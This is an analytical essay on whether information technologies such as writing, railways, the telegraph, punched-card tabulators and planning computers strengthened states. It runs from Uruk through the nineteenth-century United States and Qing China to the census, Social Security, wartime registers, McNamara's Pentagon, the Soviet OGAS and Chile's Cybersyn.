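People in the region had kept accounts long before that. They counted with clay tokens, later enclosed the tokens in hollow clay balls, and pressed them into the surface to show what was inside. Eventually they flattened the balls into tablets marked with a number and a sign for the commodity. Benati and colleagues call this stage proto-writing. With true writing, scribes could also list people and resources and bring many transactions together in one document. The great majority of the 3,000 to 5,000 earliest texts from Uruk are administrative.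 Scribes worked out future debts and the growth of herds. They also counted dependent labourers by sex and age, using accounting methods developed for livestock, which made it easier to keep track of the labourers, who may not have welcomed it.

The researchers could not observe whether the people of Uruk obeyed their rulers, so they relied on archaeological evidence. They treated public buildings, and the size of the largest one, as signs that a government could raise resources and organise labour. They took seals carved with scenes of authority or supervised work as signs of an administration with several levels, along with images of a "priest-king", a bearded man in a net skirt who was probably a ruler or a chief ritual official. City walls and metal weapons were their measures of coercive power. They then compared each site with itself at earlier dates, adjusting for changes shared by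 all the sites and for temperature and rainfall.

Sites that adopted true writing later had more and larger public buildings, and more signs of layered administration. Effects measured fifty years after adoption, to allow time for building, were much the same. True writing had no measurable effect on walls or weapons, which were associated with proto-writing instead. Cities seem to have organised their defence before they had much of a bureaucracy.

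However, when the researchers accounted for religious rule, the effect of writing disappeared on every measure they re-tested except seals. Writing spread to cities governed by religious elites, and the researchers found no sign of it in this period in cities under more secular, clan-based rulers. Once writing existed, neither a city's size nor its distance from Uruk predicted whether the city would adopt it.

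Benati and colleagues suggest that temple rule led to writing, which then made the temples more capable. In the north, leaders drew their followers from their own kin, and family obligation helped ensure that people did their share. Southern temples employed large numbers of unrelated people. They could not rely on goodwill to get grain and labour from strangers, so they needed a record of what each person owed.

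The evidence is equally consistent with temples putting up large buildings and appointing officials for their own reasons, and adopting writing as well, without writing causing the rest. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence from a clan-ruled city that took up writing, and the sample contains none. Some of the measures are also imperfect. An image of a priest-king shows who was in charge at least as much as how well he administered the city, so it is not surprising that such images went with religious rule. The sample consists of well-excavated sites with long histories of occupation, and a dig in a monumental quarter is likely to turn up both large buildings and the tablets that officials left inside them. The researchers plan to extend the work to about 70 sites, and they say that archaeological evidence does not permit a clean causal design.

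The Inka and the Asante ran large states without writing, so it was evidently not necessary for one. Its effect also seems to have varied with the institutions that controlled it. Benati and colleagues describe a working paper by Cheng, Stasavage and Wang on a later technology, woodblock printing, which Buddhist monks in China developed while competing with Taoists and Confucians. The Tang and Northern Song dynasties used it to recruit a large bureaucracy from a wide pool of talent. In medieval Europe the Church had a monopoly on the written word and no rival religion, which Cheng and colleagues argue delayed both printing and the growth of states.

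### Railways and the reach of Washington

Mastrorocco and Teso's *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (2026) uses government staff lists from the nineteenth-century United States to test the sociologist Max Weber's idea that a modern bureaucracy becomes possible only when the centre can communicate easily with its officials. It treats the growth of government as a principal-agent problem, in which politicians in Washington were the superiors and customs collectors and land agents across the country were their subordinates.

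The politicians had good reason to worry. Customs collectors sometimes undervalued imports to attract ships to their ports and earn more fees. The collector of New York from 1829 to 1838 is thought to have made more than $1 million through embezzlement and bribes. Inspectors from the Land Office, which dealt with public land on the frontier, usually visited each branch once a year, which left plenty of time for fraud. In 1851 the Treasury appointed eight appraisers to inspect the customs offices. Mastrorocco and Teso calculate that in the median district an appraiser needed about 148 hours of uninterrupted travel to visit every office and report back to Washington. The two most remote districts needed 440 hours. The railways of 1890 would have cut these times by about half.

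Politicians could not supervise their officials, so they appointed people they trusted. When the novelist Nathaniel Hawthorne became surveyor of the customs district of Salem and Beverly in 1846, he asked the Treasury to replace two inspectors with two "firm friends of the administration". This system, which Weber called patrimonial, made some sense, because loyal officials need less supervision. But a leader knows a limited number of loyal people, and the next leader will want to replace them with his own. When the presidency changed in 1861, 72% of federal employees left their posts.

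By this reasoning, a government has three options for each county. It can open no office, fill one with loyalists, or appoint officials on merit and inspect them. If inspection becomes cheaper, opening offices will become worthwhile in some additional counties, and patronage will become less useful where offices were already worthwhile.

To test this, Mastrorocco and Teso digitised 15,801 pages of the *Official Register*, a list of federal employees that the government published every two years. The records cover 304,441 people from 1817 to 1905 and give each person's job, workplace and state of birth. They exclude the armed forces, the courts, the Post Office and a few smaller services. The rest of the government grew from 917 employees in 1817 to 5,856 in 1859 and 79,835 in 1905. Until 1859 only about 15% of counties had a federal employee, and then the share began to rise.

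They also estimated how long it took to get from each county to Washington in each decade, by the fastest combination of stagecoach, boat and train. They assumed that trains ran at 13 miles an hour in 1830 and 37 in 1900, while stagecoaches stayed at 7.5 throughout. The core of their model, in simplified form, is

presence = county constant + year constant + β × log(travel time to Washington) + controls

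where presence is 1 if the county has a federal employee and 0 if it has none. The county constant absorbs whatever is permanent about a county, such as a harbour. The year constant absorbs events that affected the whole country, such as the need for more taxes during the Civil War. Using the logarithm means that equal proportional changes count equally, so shortening a journey from 100 hours to 50 matters as much as shortening one from 20 hours to 10. The number of interest is β, which should be negative if faster travel brought the government in.

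Railways also made counties richer. A county with a new station soon had more people and more business to tax, which would attract federal officials even if the travel time to Washington made no difference. Mastrorocco and Teso therefore allowed for the amount of track in each county, so that their estimate comes only from changes to the railway network elsewhere. They also allowed for market access, a measure of how cheaply a county could trade with all the others, weighted by population. In effect, they compared counties that gained the same amount of track and the same access to markets, but not the same improvement in the journey to Washington.

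Two counties in Ohio show how such a difference can arise. Neither Adams nor Medina county gained a railway between 1840 and 1860, and their access to markets improved almost identically. Yet in the 1840s the journey to Washington became 20% shorter from Medina and only 4% shorter from Adams. In the 1850s it shortened more from Adams (48%) than from Medina (33%), because of new lines elsewhere.

To check whether faster travel to Washington mattered because it was good for business, the researchers repeated the analysis with eight other cities, including New York, Chicago and New Orleans. These cities were much more important to the economy, but a faster journey to them made no difference to whether a county had a federal office. Travel time to Washington in one decade was also unrelated to federal presence in the decade before. The two would have been related if railway builders had simply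 followed the government.

Controlling for local track and market access cut the estimated effect of travel time by about half, so a comparison without those controls would have attributed a good deal of ordinary economic growth to the inspectors. The remaining effect was still large, and the published figures imply that halving the journey to Washington raised a county's chance of having a federal office by about eight percentage points. By the end of the century the average journey took about 30% as long as in 1820. Mastrorocco and Teso estimate that without this change the share of counties with a federal presence would have been 14.5 percentage points lower, a difference of 404 counties, or about a quarter of those that had one. The share rose from about 15% to about 60% over the period, so faster travel to Washington accounts for roughly a third of the increase.

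Faster travel increased the number of managers and clerks, whose work is hard to judge from a distance, but had no significant effect on the number of manual workers, whom the government often paid by the day or by the piece. The increase came in the tax bureaus, where an official could take a bribe to undervalue a cargo, but not in the War, Navy and Interior departments. Washington was also more likely to station a manager locally where the journey was shorter, even among counties with equal numbers of staff. This contradicts the rival explanation that railways mattered mainly because headquarters could now solve local officials' problems for them, since that would have reduced the need for managers in the field.

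The signs of patronage also weakened. When one county's travel time to Washington was one standard deviation (a measure of variation) shorter than another's, its turnover of managers and clerks over two years was ten percentage points lower. People who worked in the same office there were also about half as likely to share a surname, which is a rough sign of family ties. After the Civil War the federal government employed few people born in the former Confederate states, presumably because it did not trust them, but it employed noticeably more of them in counties it could reach more quickly. There was no such pattern before the war. The surname evidence is crude, since unrelated people can share a surname, but it is consistent with the other results.

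The study omits the Post Office, whose staff lists were enormous (1,922 pages in 1905 alone) and gave little detail. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for supervision as the cause is indirect, because they observe travel times and staff lists but no inspections. Shorter journeys also made it easier for a congressman or local party boss to reach Washington and ask for an office in his county. The test with other cities cannot rule out this explanation, because only Washington had offices to give. The concentration in tax bureaus makes lobbying a less likely explanation, although customs posts were themselves sought after.

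More importantly, the study measures only whether the government was present, not whether it did its job. Mastrorocco and Teso leave the performance of local offices to future research. They do find that factories were larger and towns grew more in counties whose journey to Washington had shortened, and suggest that less corruption may be part of the reason, but they present this only as a possibility to investigate. The 2023 working paper also used the spread of the telegraph, while the published article relies on railways alone. Trains could carry both inspectors and their letters, so the study cannot separate the movement of people from the movement of messages.

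### The telegraph in China

The telegraph carries messages but not inspectors, so it gives a better idea of what information can do on its own. China began building its network in 1881, mostly for military purposes. If the army decided where the lines went, the places that got them early did not necessarily have better magistrates or richer merchants, which makes it easier for researchers to isolate the telegraph's effect. However, places that matter to an army may differ in other ways.

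Most of this research uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price of rice in one prefecture (a district made up of several counties) varies by 40% over a typical year before the telegraph arrives and by 30% afterwards. In a prefecture without a telegraph, the variation falls from 40% to 35% over the same years. Researchers would then attribute only five points of the ten-point fall to the telegraph, because the other five would probably have happened anyway. The method works only if the two places would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

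*Telegraph, Media, and State Information Capacity* (2025), a study from the Centre for Quantitative History at the University of Hong Kong, addresses state capacity most directly. It uses the military origin of the telegraph lines to measure how much they helped the Qing government learn about natural disasters in the provinces and provide famine relief. The court badly needed better information because it relied on officials to report failed harvests, and they had their own reasons to report a disaster, exaggerate it or keep quiet.

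Miao, Noe and Yan (2024), in *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing*, studied these choices through memorials, the confidential reports that senior officials sent to the emperor. They treat reporting as a strategic decision. An official who disclosed a colleague's misconduct risked retaliation and might gain more by colluding with the colleague. In imperial China, closer control could also make reports worse. Counties had managed some revenues without supervision. When the central government replaced these with transfers from the provinces, shortfalls in central revenue grew, and the counties appear to have evaded the rules partly by manipulating their disaster reports. A telegraph line speeds up whatever report an official decides to send, but it helps the court directly only if someone else can also send a report.

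The court also kept its older system. Thompson (2015), in *The Wire*, describes express couriers working alongside the Imperial Telegraph Administration, a privately owned company. In 1900 the Boxer Uprising, a violent movement against foreigners and Christians, reached Beijing. The city lost its telegraph connections while the foreign legations were under siege, but the couriers kept running. Had the court dismissed them to save money, it would have been cut off from its provinces during the war.

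The clearest measured gains came in the rice trade. Gao and Lei (2021), in *Communication Infrastructure and Stabilizing Food Prices*, found that extreme prices became rarer and less extreme in places with a telegraph. Bad weather nearby also raised local prices less than before. A chart from the study, published by the American Economic Association, shows almost no difference in the highest prices of good rice between connected and unconnected regions in the twelve months before the telegraph arrived, as one would expect if the two groups had been changing in step. Afterwards, extreme prices dropped sharply in the connected regions.

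Hao, Li and Nye (2021), in *Wiring China*, used data on pairs of Chinese prefectures from 1870 to 1911. Once both prefectures in a pair were connected to the telegraph, the gap between their rice prices shrank by 6.6 points, about 17% of the average gap. Prices also rose less when floods or drought struck.

The evidence suggests that merchants produced much of this result, though a government could have done so by using the telegraph to direct grain from its own stores to hungry districts. *Wiring China* reports that the effect was larger in prefectures that were home to a group of long-distance traders, and in those where such traders had a clubhouse. The telegraph also strengthened the traders who already dominated the market. In one surviving telegram, a Mr Li told his supplier in Suzhou to buy 3,200 shi of rice (a shi is roughly a hundred litres) instead of cotton cloth and to ship it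 quickly, perhaps because the price had jumped in Shanghai. Hayek would have recognised this arrangement, in which nobody in Beijing had to know about the shortage, decide what to do about it or get an official to obey. The state contributed by having the lines built, largely for another purpose.

Not everyone gained from the telegraph. Gao and Lei found that prices in connected places became more sensitive to bad weather in other connected places. Prices became steadier where they had been unstable, but less steady where they had been stable. This makes sense, because rice sent to relieve one prefecture raised the price of what was left in another. The telegraph probably did more good than harm across the country, because a sudden doubling of food prices harms a poor family much more than a small rise does, though price records don't show who went hungry.

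In a similar study of credit, *Telegraph and capital market integration*, Hao and Wang (2025) found that a telegraph connection reduced the difference in interest rates between two prefectures by 1.27 percentage points, with a stronger effect where institutions were better and transport was easier. A lender who learns by telegraph that borrowers in another city will pay more still has to get his money there and trust that he will get it back. Economists often find that a technology brings benefits only when combined with some change in staffing, rules or incentives, which they call a complementary reform.

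### News for American voters

The telegraph also informed voters. In the argument for AI, better-informed voters keep ministers from ignoring good advice. The United States in the 1840s is a partial test of this idea, because the telegraph began to bring daily news from Washington to towns that had waited for the mail.

The economist Tianyi Wang measured how far each county was from the nearest daily newspaper with a telegraph connection to Washington. For many counties, this distance shrank because of distant new lines that local people could not have influenced. As in the study of railways, distant changes in a network give a fairer comparison than local ones. Wang compared voter turnout across counties where the distance had shrunk by different amounts between 1840 and 1852, and found that access to telegraphed news increased turnout in presidential elections.

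An analysis of more than a hundred small-town weekly papers shows how this might have happened. With better access to the news, the papers printed more about Congress, the presidency and the growing quarrel over slavery. So people read more about national politics, and more of them voted. But Wang found little evidence that the news changed the parties' shares of the vote or how members of Congress voted on bills.

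Congressmen whose constituents knew more about them seem to have gone on voting much as before, which is discouraging for anyone who expects information to discipline politicians. The result does not settle the matter, because newspapers supplied news, often with a partisan slant, whereas Shulman's AI adviser would also tell voters which policies had worked. The study also covers only a dozen years, when slavery divided the country so deeply that many voters may not have been open to persuasion.

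### Better staff without a new machine

The American government also improved in this period for reasons other than technology. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced hiring on merit for some federal jobs, in place of appointment by politicians. It covered only a small share of positions at first, and merit hiring was extended to most of the others over later decades.

*Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2023) studies the Pendleton Act's effect on the Post Office, which Mastrorocco and Teso had to leave out, and finds that the reform improved the performance of post offices. The improvement came from changes in how the government chose its staff and whether it could dismiss them after an election, since the Act did not change the letters, the streets or the postmen's equipment. The study is valuable here because it measures how well offices did their work, whereas the railway study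 shows only that the offices existed.

The two changes may have helped each other. Mastrorocco and Teso found less turnover and less hiring through personal connections in places that Washington could reach quickly, and they suggest that reform may speed up a change that easier supervision makes possible, especially where entrenched groups resist it. In their national data, staff turnover rose until the end of the 1850s and then declined, and the share of workers who had a namesake in the same office was already falling in the 1830s, so some of the decline in patronage after 1883 probably continued an earlier trend. But the Act also reached some offices much earlier than others, and if those offices tended to be in well-connected places, part of the railway's apparent effect on turnover could be due to the law.

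The order of events differs between cases. In Mesopotamia, the temple organisation seems to have existed before the writing that served it. In the United States, tests on earlier decades suggest that the railway came before the federal office. The one exception is that the number of clerks in a county was related to travel times in the following decade, though more weakly than to those in the same decade. Either the government was sending clerks to places that were about to become easier to reach, or something else was attracting both clerks and railways.

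## Case histories of tabulating machines and planning computers

Mastrorocco and Teso could compare hundreds of American counties because the journey to Washington shortened at different times in different places. Most of the machines that twentieth-century governments bought to handle information went to a single office, so researchers have nothing similar to compare it with. They rely instead on case histories, which reconstruct one episode from budgets, memoranda and people's memories. A good case history can establish the order of events, who saw the information, and what reasons people gave for their decisions, but it can't show what would have happened without the machine. Historians also tend to choose triumphs and fiascos, and rarely write about offices where a new tabulator changed little.

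Some of these machines sped up existing clerical work, such as counting a population or adding up wages. Others were supposed to help officials decide things like which weapons to buy or how much steel a factory should make. One might expect machines to help most where people agree on the goal and mistakes show up quickly. A clerk can check a total the same afternoon, but a general may not learn for years that he misjudged a war. Many of the famous cases fit this pattern, but several do not.

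### Counting Americans

The American census has an agreed purpose, since the constitution requires a count to share out seats in Congress. *Census Technology, Politics, and Institutional Change, 1790-2020* describes how it still went badly wrong in 1840. The form had eighty narrow columns, and some enumerators in the North entered white residents with mental illness in the column for black residents. The results implied that one black person in fourteen was insane or "idiotic" in Maine, but only one in 4,310 in Louisiana. John C. Calhoun, the secretary of state responsible for the census, cited the figures as evidence that freedom harmed black people. A physician, Edward Jarvis, soon found that many of the northern towns concerned had no black residents, but Calhoun still refused to correct the figures.

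From 1850, each person had a separate line on the form, and enumerators sent the forms to Washington instead of adding up the columns themselves. This prevented the old mistake but created a huge amount of clerical work. Clerks went through every form at least seven times, making tally marks for a different set of tables each time. The Census Office needed 170 clerks for the 1850 census and 1,495 for the 1880 census.

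The office's chief clerk, Charles Seaton, patented an early remedy in 1872, a wooden box with rollers that brought the columns of a tally sheet closer together. The superintendent's test found that it raised a clerk's output from 29 pages a day to 124, and Congress paid Seaton $15,000. According to *Capturing the American People*, a longer version of Ruggles and Magnuson's history, a later analysis found that the increase had been greatly exaggerated.

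Before the 1890 census, the office held a contest for a better system. Herman Hollerith, a former employee, proposed to record each person as a pattern of holes in a card. An operator put the card in a press that looked somewhat like a waffle iron and pulled down the handle, which lowered 288 spring-loaded pins. The card pushed back every pin that didn't meet a hole. Each pin that did went through into a small cup of mercury and completed an electrical circuit, which moved one of forty dials forward. Operators could set the machine to count combinations, so that a dial moved only for a card with holes for "white", "female" and "native-born". The current also opened the lid of one of 24 compartments in a sorting box, which showed the operator where to drop the card. Clerks could reuse the sorted piles for another table, whereas with tally marks they had to start each table from scratch.

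The contestants had to process the records of 10,491 residents of St Louis. The Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine* gives the times. Hollerith prepared his tables in 5.5 hours, while his two rivals, who used coloured chips and paper slips, needed 44.5 and 55.5. But everyone first had to copy the records, which took Hollerith 72.5 hours and his rivals 100.5 and 144.5. Copying took 93% of Hollerith's time, so although his machine counted eight or ten times as fast, he finished the whole job only about twice as fast.

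Punching cards was also the bottleneck in the census itself. A clerk could punch about 500 cards a day, while an operator at the press could read 7,000 or 8,000. At those rates, punching cards for 63 million Americans took about 126,000 working days, roughly fifteen times as much labour as running all the cards through the press once. Punching was still the bottleneck in 1950, when the bureau employed nearly 2,000 operators for more than fourteen months to punch the cards.

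Sources disagree on how much time the machines saved in 1890. The Library of Congress (2021) says that tabulation took eight years for the 1880 census and two and a half for 1890. WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024) gives estimates of the saving from a month and a half to three years. The answer depends partly on when a census counts as finished. Hollerith got his machines back in 1894, but the Census Bureau's *About the 1890 Decennial Census* says that some work continued until July 1897. Perhaps the best evidence of speed is WETA's report that by December 1891 the office had published ten times as much as at the same point a decade earlier.

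The machines did not make the census cheaper overall. The 1880 figures come from the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census Historical Facts*, and the 1890 figures come from the Bureau's page on that year in the same series.

| | 1880 | 1890 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 50.2 million | 63.0 million |
| Enumerators | 31,382 | 46,408 |
| Total cost | $5.8 million | $11.5 million |
| Cost per resident | 11.5 cents | 18.3 cents |
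| Pages published | 21,458 | 26,408 |

WETA says the machines cut the cost by $5 million, but that must be relative to a guess at what a hand count would have cost. The Census Office estimated that they saved $580,000 in wages, and it paid Hollerith $230,390 in rent. That leaves a saving of about $350,000, or 3% of the census's total cost, and even this estimate came from the office that had chosen the machine. Tabulators could not reduce the cost of sending 46,408 enumerators to people's doors. The government did get more statistics, and could cross-classify people in ways that would have been very laborious with tally marks.

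The office that rented the machines was temporary. Congress set one up for each census and then closed it, and made it permanent only in 1902, long after most European countries had permanent statistical offices. Its director, Simon North, thought Hollerith was overcharging. In 1905 he persuaded Congress to give him $40,000 to develop tabulating machinery, and two years later he opened a government machine shop, which recruited four of Hollerith's engineers. Hollerith lobbied successfully to have North fired, then sued North's successor without success. The bureau processed the 1910 census mainly on machines from its own shop, and it designed much of its own equipment until the 1990s. Ruggles and Magnuson give this permanent, expert staff much of the credit for the later improvements.

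Congress could still ignore the results. Clerks also tabulated the 1920 census from punched cards, but Congress did not redistribute its seats afterward, because rural members feared losing power to the cities.

### A record for every worker

The Social Security Act of 1935 promised Americans old-age benefits that depended on what they had earned. The government therefore had to record each covered worker's wages under the right name for decades. The Social Security Administration's *Research Note #6* says that about 26 million workers needed a Social Security number before payroll reporting began in January 1937. A French industrial expert advised the government to abandon the whole idea.

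Cronin (1985), in *Fifty Years of Operations in the Social Security Administration*, describes how officials chose a way to identify workers. They considered filing workers by name until they found 33 John Smiths in the Washington telephone book. Some wanted the Social Security number to include the year of birth, which would have helped with filing. Others pointed out that employers avoided older workers, so many applicants would lie about their age and clerks would later have to sort out the discrepancies by hand. The planners left the year out.

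The Social Security Board, which ran the scheme, had no local offices, so it used the Post Office's 45,000 offices. Postal staff listed the employers in their area, gave them forms for their workers, and sent the completed forms to about 1,000 post offices where typists made out the cards. Post offices received more than 22 million applications in less than a month. Registration came before any tabulating machine recorded a wage, and it depended on an organisation that already knew where people worked.

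The machines came into use when employers began to report wages. The board had asked 90 companies how to keep the records and ended up with three serious proposals. The calculating-machine makers Burroughs and Monroe proposed manual bookkeeping. International Business Machines (IBM), which had grown out of Hollerith's company, proposed punched cards. IBM also developed a new machine for the job, the collator, which could compare and merge two sets of cards at 240 to 480 cards a minute. Clerks punched a card for each wage report, checked the totals, and ran the cards through machines that printed the amounts in each worker's ledger.

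Frances Perkins, the labor secretary who had directed the planning of Social Security, recalled a colleague telling her that the new IBM machines could handle the record-keeping. *The birth of Social Security*, IBM's own history, says the company won the contract because no one else could do the job. Cronin's account makes this doubtful. The three proposals would have cost nearly the same to run, so cost did not affect the decision, and the committee chose punched cards because they would adapt better to new procedures and more work. Two companies evidently believed that clerks could do the job by hand. Perkins was also speaking at a 25th anniversary celebration, where she was unlikely to raise doubts about the equipment. The machines probably mattered less in 1937 than later, when there were more than 100 million records to update.

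The purpose of the records was also clear, and the agency could find its mistakes before workers retired. It kept carbon copies, indexed names by sound to catch variations in spelling, and balanced the figures before posting them. But other agencies began using the Social Security number for their own purposes, the tax authorities in 1962 and the armed forces in 1967. Puckett, in *The Story of the Social Security Number*, calls it a nearly universal identifier.

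### Finding people in wartime

The Social Security Board also considered giving each worker a metal token. It dropped the plan after newspapers in New York and Chicago published pictures of metal discs on chains, which many readers thought excessive regimentation. American officials had earlier made some Native Americans wear metal tags. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) quotes the memoir of an officer at the San Carlos reservation in Arizona, where officials taking a census in 1884 gave every man a numbered brass tag and required him to wear it at all times. An officer looking for deer poachers once walked down a line of men, read their tags, and picked out the ones he wanted.

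In 1938 the head of the Dutch statistical office proudly reported on a new population register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". Germany occupied the country in 1940, and by early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who ran the registration office, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Roma. These registers and the identity cards linked to them helped the occupiers find people to deport. About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France.

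Occupation differed in so many ways from country to country that these figures are weak evidence about the effect of registers. Seltzer and Anderson add a more telling comparison from within the Netherlands, where Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews. The likeliest explanation is that many of the refugees avoided registration. Both groups lived under the same occupiers, but the refugees had already fled the Nazis once and may have been quicker to hide.

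It is less clear how much the tabulating machines mattered. Edwin Black argued in *IBM and the Holocaust* that the company's technology helps explain why a larger share of Jews died in the Netherlands than in France. The historian David Cesarani, reviewing the book for Times Higher Education, accepted that the Nazis used the machines to count Jews and help run camps and railways. He objected that the machines only processed information people had already collected, and that Black ignored differences in the terrain, the timing of the deportations and the character of the two occupations. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* says that finding victims did not rely on modern technology, although punched-card totals from the 1939 census could show how many Jews lived in a given German city.

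Kistermann (1997), in *Locating the victims*, goes further and disputes that the German authorities used the census results in the Holocaust at all, but the Jewish Virtual Library's *Hollerith Machine* says the 1939 census became the basis for a national register of Jews. Even if it did, clerks could have compiled such a register from the paper forms. In Rwanda, the killers in 1994 used lists of residents classified as Hutu or Tutsi, which local offices had kept without punched cards.

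The machines probably mattered more in the United States, where the army wanted to know how many people of Japanese ancestry lived in each area. Hollerith's system was well suited to sorting cards by race and place. The Census Bureau published its first figures two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and in January 1942 it gave the army counts for small districts. It later supplied maps showing how many lived on each city block, and sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with the removal and internment. In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson had found no definitive evidence that the bureau also released individual names, but in 2007 they reported that it had given the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area in 1943.

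The officials in these cases had a clear goal and worked towards it efficiently, which made the results worse. They also had little of a principal-agent problem, because some subordinates offered more than their superiors had asked for. Seltzer and Anderson think most of the twentieth-century statisticians they studied acted more from professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism than from ideology. After the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the register. Not recording such information is a more dependable protection than a promise of confidentiality, which Congress set aside in both world wars.

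### Advice that worked: the size of convoys

During the Second World War, British scientists began using records of past operations to advise commanders on tactics, a practice they called operational research. It needed little machinery beyond desk calculators. One of its best-known successes concerned the merchant convoys that German submarines attacked in the Atlantic. The Admiralty preferred convoys of about forty ships because it thought larger ones would be better targets. A group led by the physicist Patrick Blackett found that convoys of more than forty ships had lost about 1.1% of their ships, and smaller ones about 2.5%.

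Larger convoys might have had better luck or better weather, so the group looked for a reason and found three. A submarine was about as likely to find a small convoy as a large one. Its chance of getting past the escorts depended on how many there were per mile of perimeter. Once inside, it sank about the same number of ships whatever the size of the convoy, because there were always more targets than it could attack.

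Some simple geometry, with invented distances, shows how this favours large convoys. Suppose forty ships fill a circle with a radius of 2 miles, and seven escorts patrol 3 miles outside its edge. Their ring is about 31 miles long (2π × 5), so each escort guards 4.5 miles. If two such convoys sail together, the area of the circle doubles, but its radius grows only by a factor of √2, to 2.8 miles. The ring is now about 37 miles long, and each of the fourteen escorts guards only 2.6 miles. Even if the closer guard made no difference, submarines would have half as many convoys to find and would sink the same number of ships from each one they found, so total losses would halve.

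Blackett asked himself whether he would send his own children in a large convoy, and decided that he would. The Admiralty accepted the advice in the spring of 1943. Losses fell steeply within months, but long-range aircraft, additional escorts and better intelligence about the submarines also contributed. Nobody can say how much of the fall was due to convoy size. The admirals and the scientists wanted the same thing, and they could see the result of each crossing within weeks. Blackett's group also worked inside the Admiralty, close to the people who could act on its findings.

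### McNamara's numbers

Robert McNamara had worked on statistical control for the American air force during the Second World War and later became president of Ford. As secretary of defense from 1961, he brought in economists, several of them from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force. They introduced the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System. Each service had previously drawn up its own budget with little regard for what the others were buying. The new system grouped spending by purpose and projected costs several years ahead. It listed air force bombers and navy missile submarines together as ways of deterring a nuclear attack, so analysts could compare how much each would add for its price.

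The system gave McNamara grounds to overrule generals and admirals, who disliked it. In 1965 President Johnson ordered civilian departments to adopt it too. Most of them had few analysts, and their purposes were harder to compare. The costs of school lunches and a new road can be calculated, but not how many lunches the road is worth. The Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971, although the Pentagon still budgets with a descendant of the system. The system lasted where a department had trained staff and a secretary who used the results to make decisions.

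The same department had no front line in Vietnam to show whether it was winning, so it counted enemy dead, captured weapons and bombing missions. From 1967 American advisers also graded more than 12,000 hamlets every month, and a computer compiled the results. Grades ran from A for secure to E for largely under enemy influence, with a separate category for hamlets the enemy controlled. Superiors judged officers by their units' body counts, so the people who supplied the numbers had reason to make them look good. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed other American generals who had served in the war, and most said the counts were often inflated.

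At the end of 1967 the hamlet system rated about two-thirds of the South Vietnamese population as relatively secure. A few weeks later, in the Tet Offensive, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities. Since the system graded villages and the offensive was aimed at cities, it had not exactly failed. But it encouraged officials to believe they were winning and did not help them anticipate the attack.

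Even honest body counts would have misled, as McNamara's own analysts explained, because the enemy started most of the fighting and could avoid it when its losses grew too heavy. The United States therefore could not exhaust the enemy by killing more soldiers. McNamara lost confidence in the strategy, and in November 1967 he recommended that Johnson stop the bombing and limit the number of troops. Johnson disagreed, and McNamara left office a few months later. The war went on even though the secretary of defense had received good analysis and accepted it. Johnson wanted a South Vietnamese government that could survive without American help, and nobody had a way to measure how close he was to getting one.

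### The Soviet network

In October 1962 one of President Kennedy's aides warned that computers would give the Soviet Union a "tremendous advantage" in running its economy. If America kept neglecting the science of automatic control, he wrote, "we are finished". Gerovitch (2008) quotes the memo and notes that the Soviet national network of computer centres that prompted this fear was never completed.

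The main advocate of the Soviet computer network that became known by its Russian initials, OGAS, was Viktor Glushkov, who directed an institute of cybernetics (the study of control and communication) in Kiev. He wanted thousands of local terminals in factories and offices, linked through regional centres to Moscow, so planners could follow the economy as it changed instead of waiting for reports. Hayek had argued that this kind of central planning could not work. The P2P Foundation's *OGAS* says Glushkov asked for at least 100 billion rubles and expected a fivefold return over fifteen years.

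He presented the plan to the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, in Stalin's former office on 1 October 1970. An extract from Benjamin Peters's book *How Not to Network a Nation* in Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016) describes the meeting. The general secretary, Leonid Brezhnev, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, were absent, according to Danny Reviews' review of the book. The P2P Foundation says the request was denied, but the review quotes Peters's description of the plan as "neither fully rejected nor approved". The following year's Communist Party congress endorsed only the expansion of local systems.

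The obstacle was a quarrel over who would control the network. The Central Statistical Administration was to run it, and Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, saw it as a threat to his ministry. By Glushkov's later account, Garbuzov suggested starting with something simpler, such as the computers he had seen turning on lights and music in a henhouse to make the hens lay more eggs. Other ministries preferred systems of their own, which gave them more freedom to bargain over their targets because nobody else could check their figures. Glushkov was politically skilled, and Peters says he was good at building alliances and trading favours. The quarrel kept the network from being tested, but it might have worked poorly even with everyone's support because Soviet computers were unreliable.

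The United States dropped a much smaller scheme because of public worry about government files on citizens, whereas Soviet officials had feared what the central government would learn about them. In the 1960s a committee of social scientists proposed a national data centre so that statistics from different federal agencies could be used together, and the Johnson administration supported it. *It’s None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, describes how Congressman Cornelius Gallagher led a campaign against it, warning that the government would have a dossier on every American.

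### Chile and the truck owners' strike

In 1971 Salvador Allende's government in Chile was nationalising companies faster than it could find managers for them. Fernando Flores, an official at the state development agency, invited Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to design a system for coordinating the companies. The New East Digital Archive compares the result, Project Cybersyn, with the larger Soviet scheme. Chile had very few computers, so the project linked factories to Santiago by telex, a network of machines that sent typed messages over wires.

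Managers were to send in a few figures each day, such as output and absences. A program in Santiago would look for unusual changes and alert the factory, and officials higher up would hear of the problem only if the factory had not solved it within an agreed time. Beer intended this to leave managers free to act on what they knew, which would have answered some of Hayek's objection. But the figures were often out of date by the time anyone had processed them. One cement factory manager heard that coal was running short and went to the mine to sort it out. He received a warning about the coal several days later.

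The network proved useful in an emergency Beer had not designed it for. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike, shops closed, and the government had to find out quickly where food and fuel were and which roads were open. Officials set up a command centre and used the telex machines to direct the trucks they still had. Eden Medina's history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes about two thousand messages a day passing through the network. The government survived the strike, and some of those involved gave the network much of the credit.

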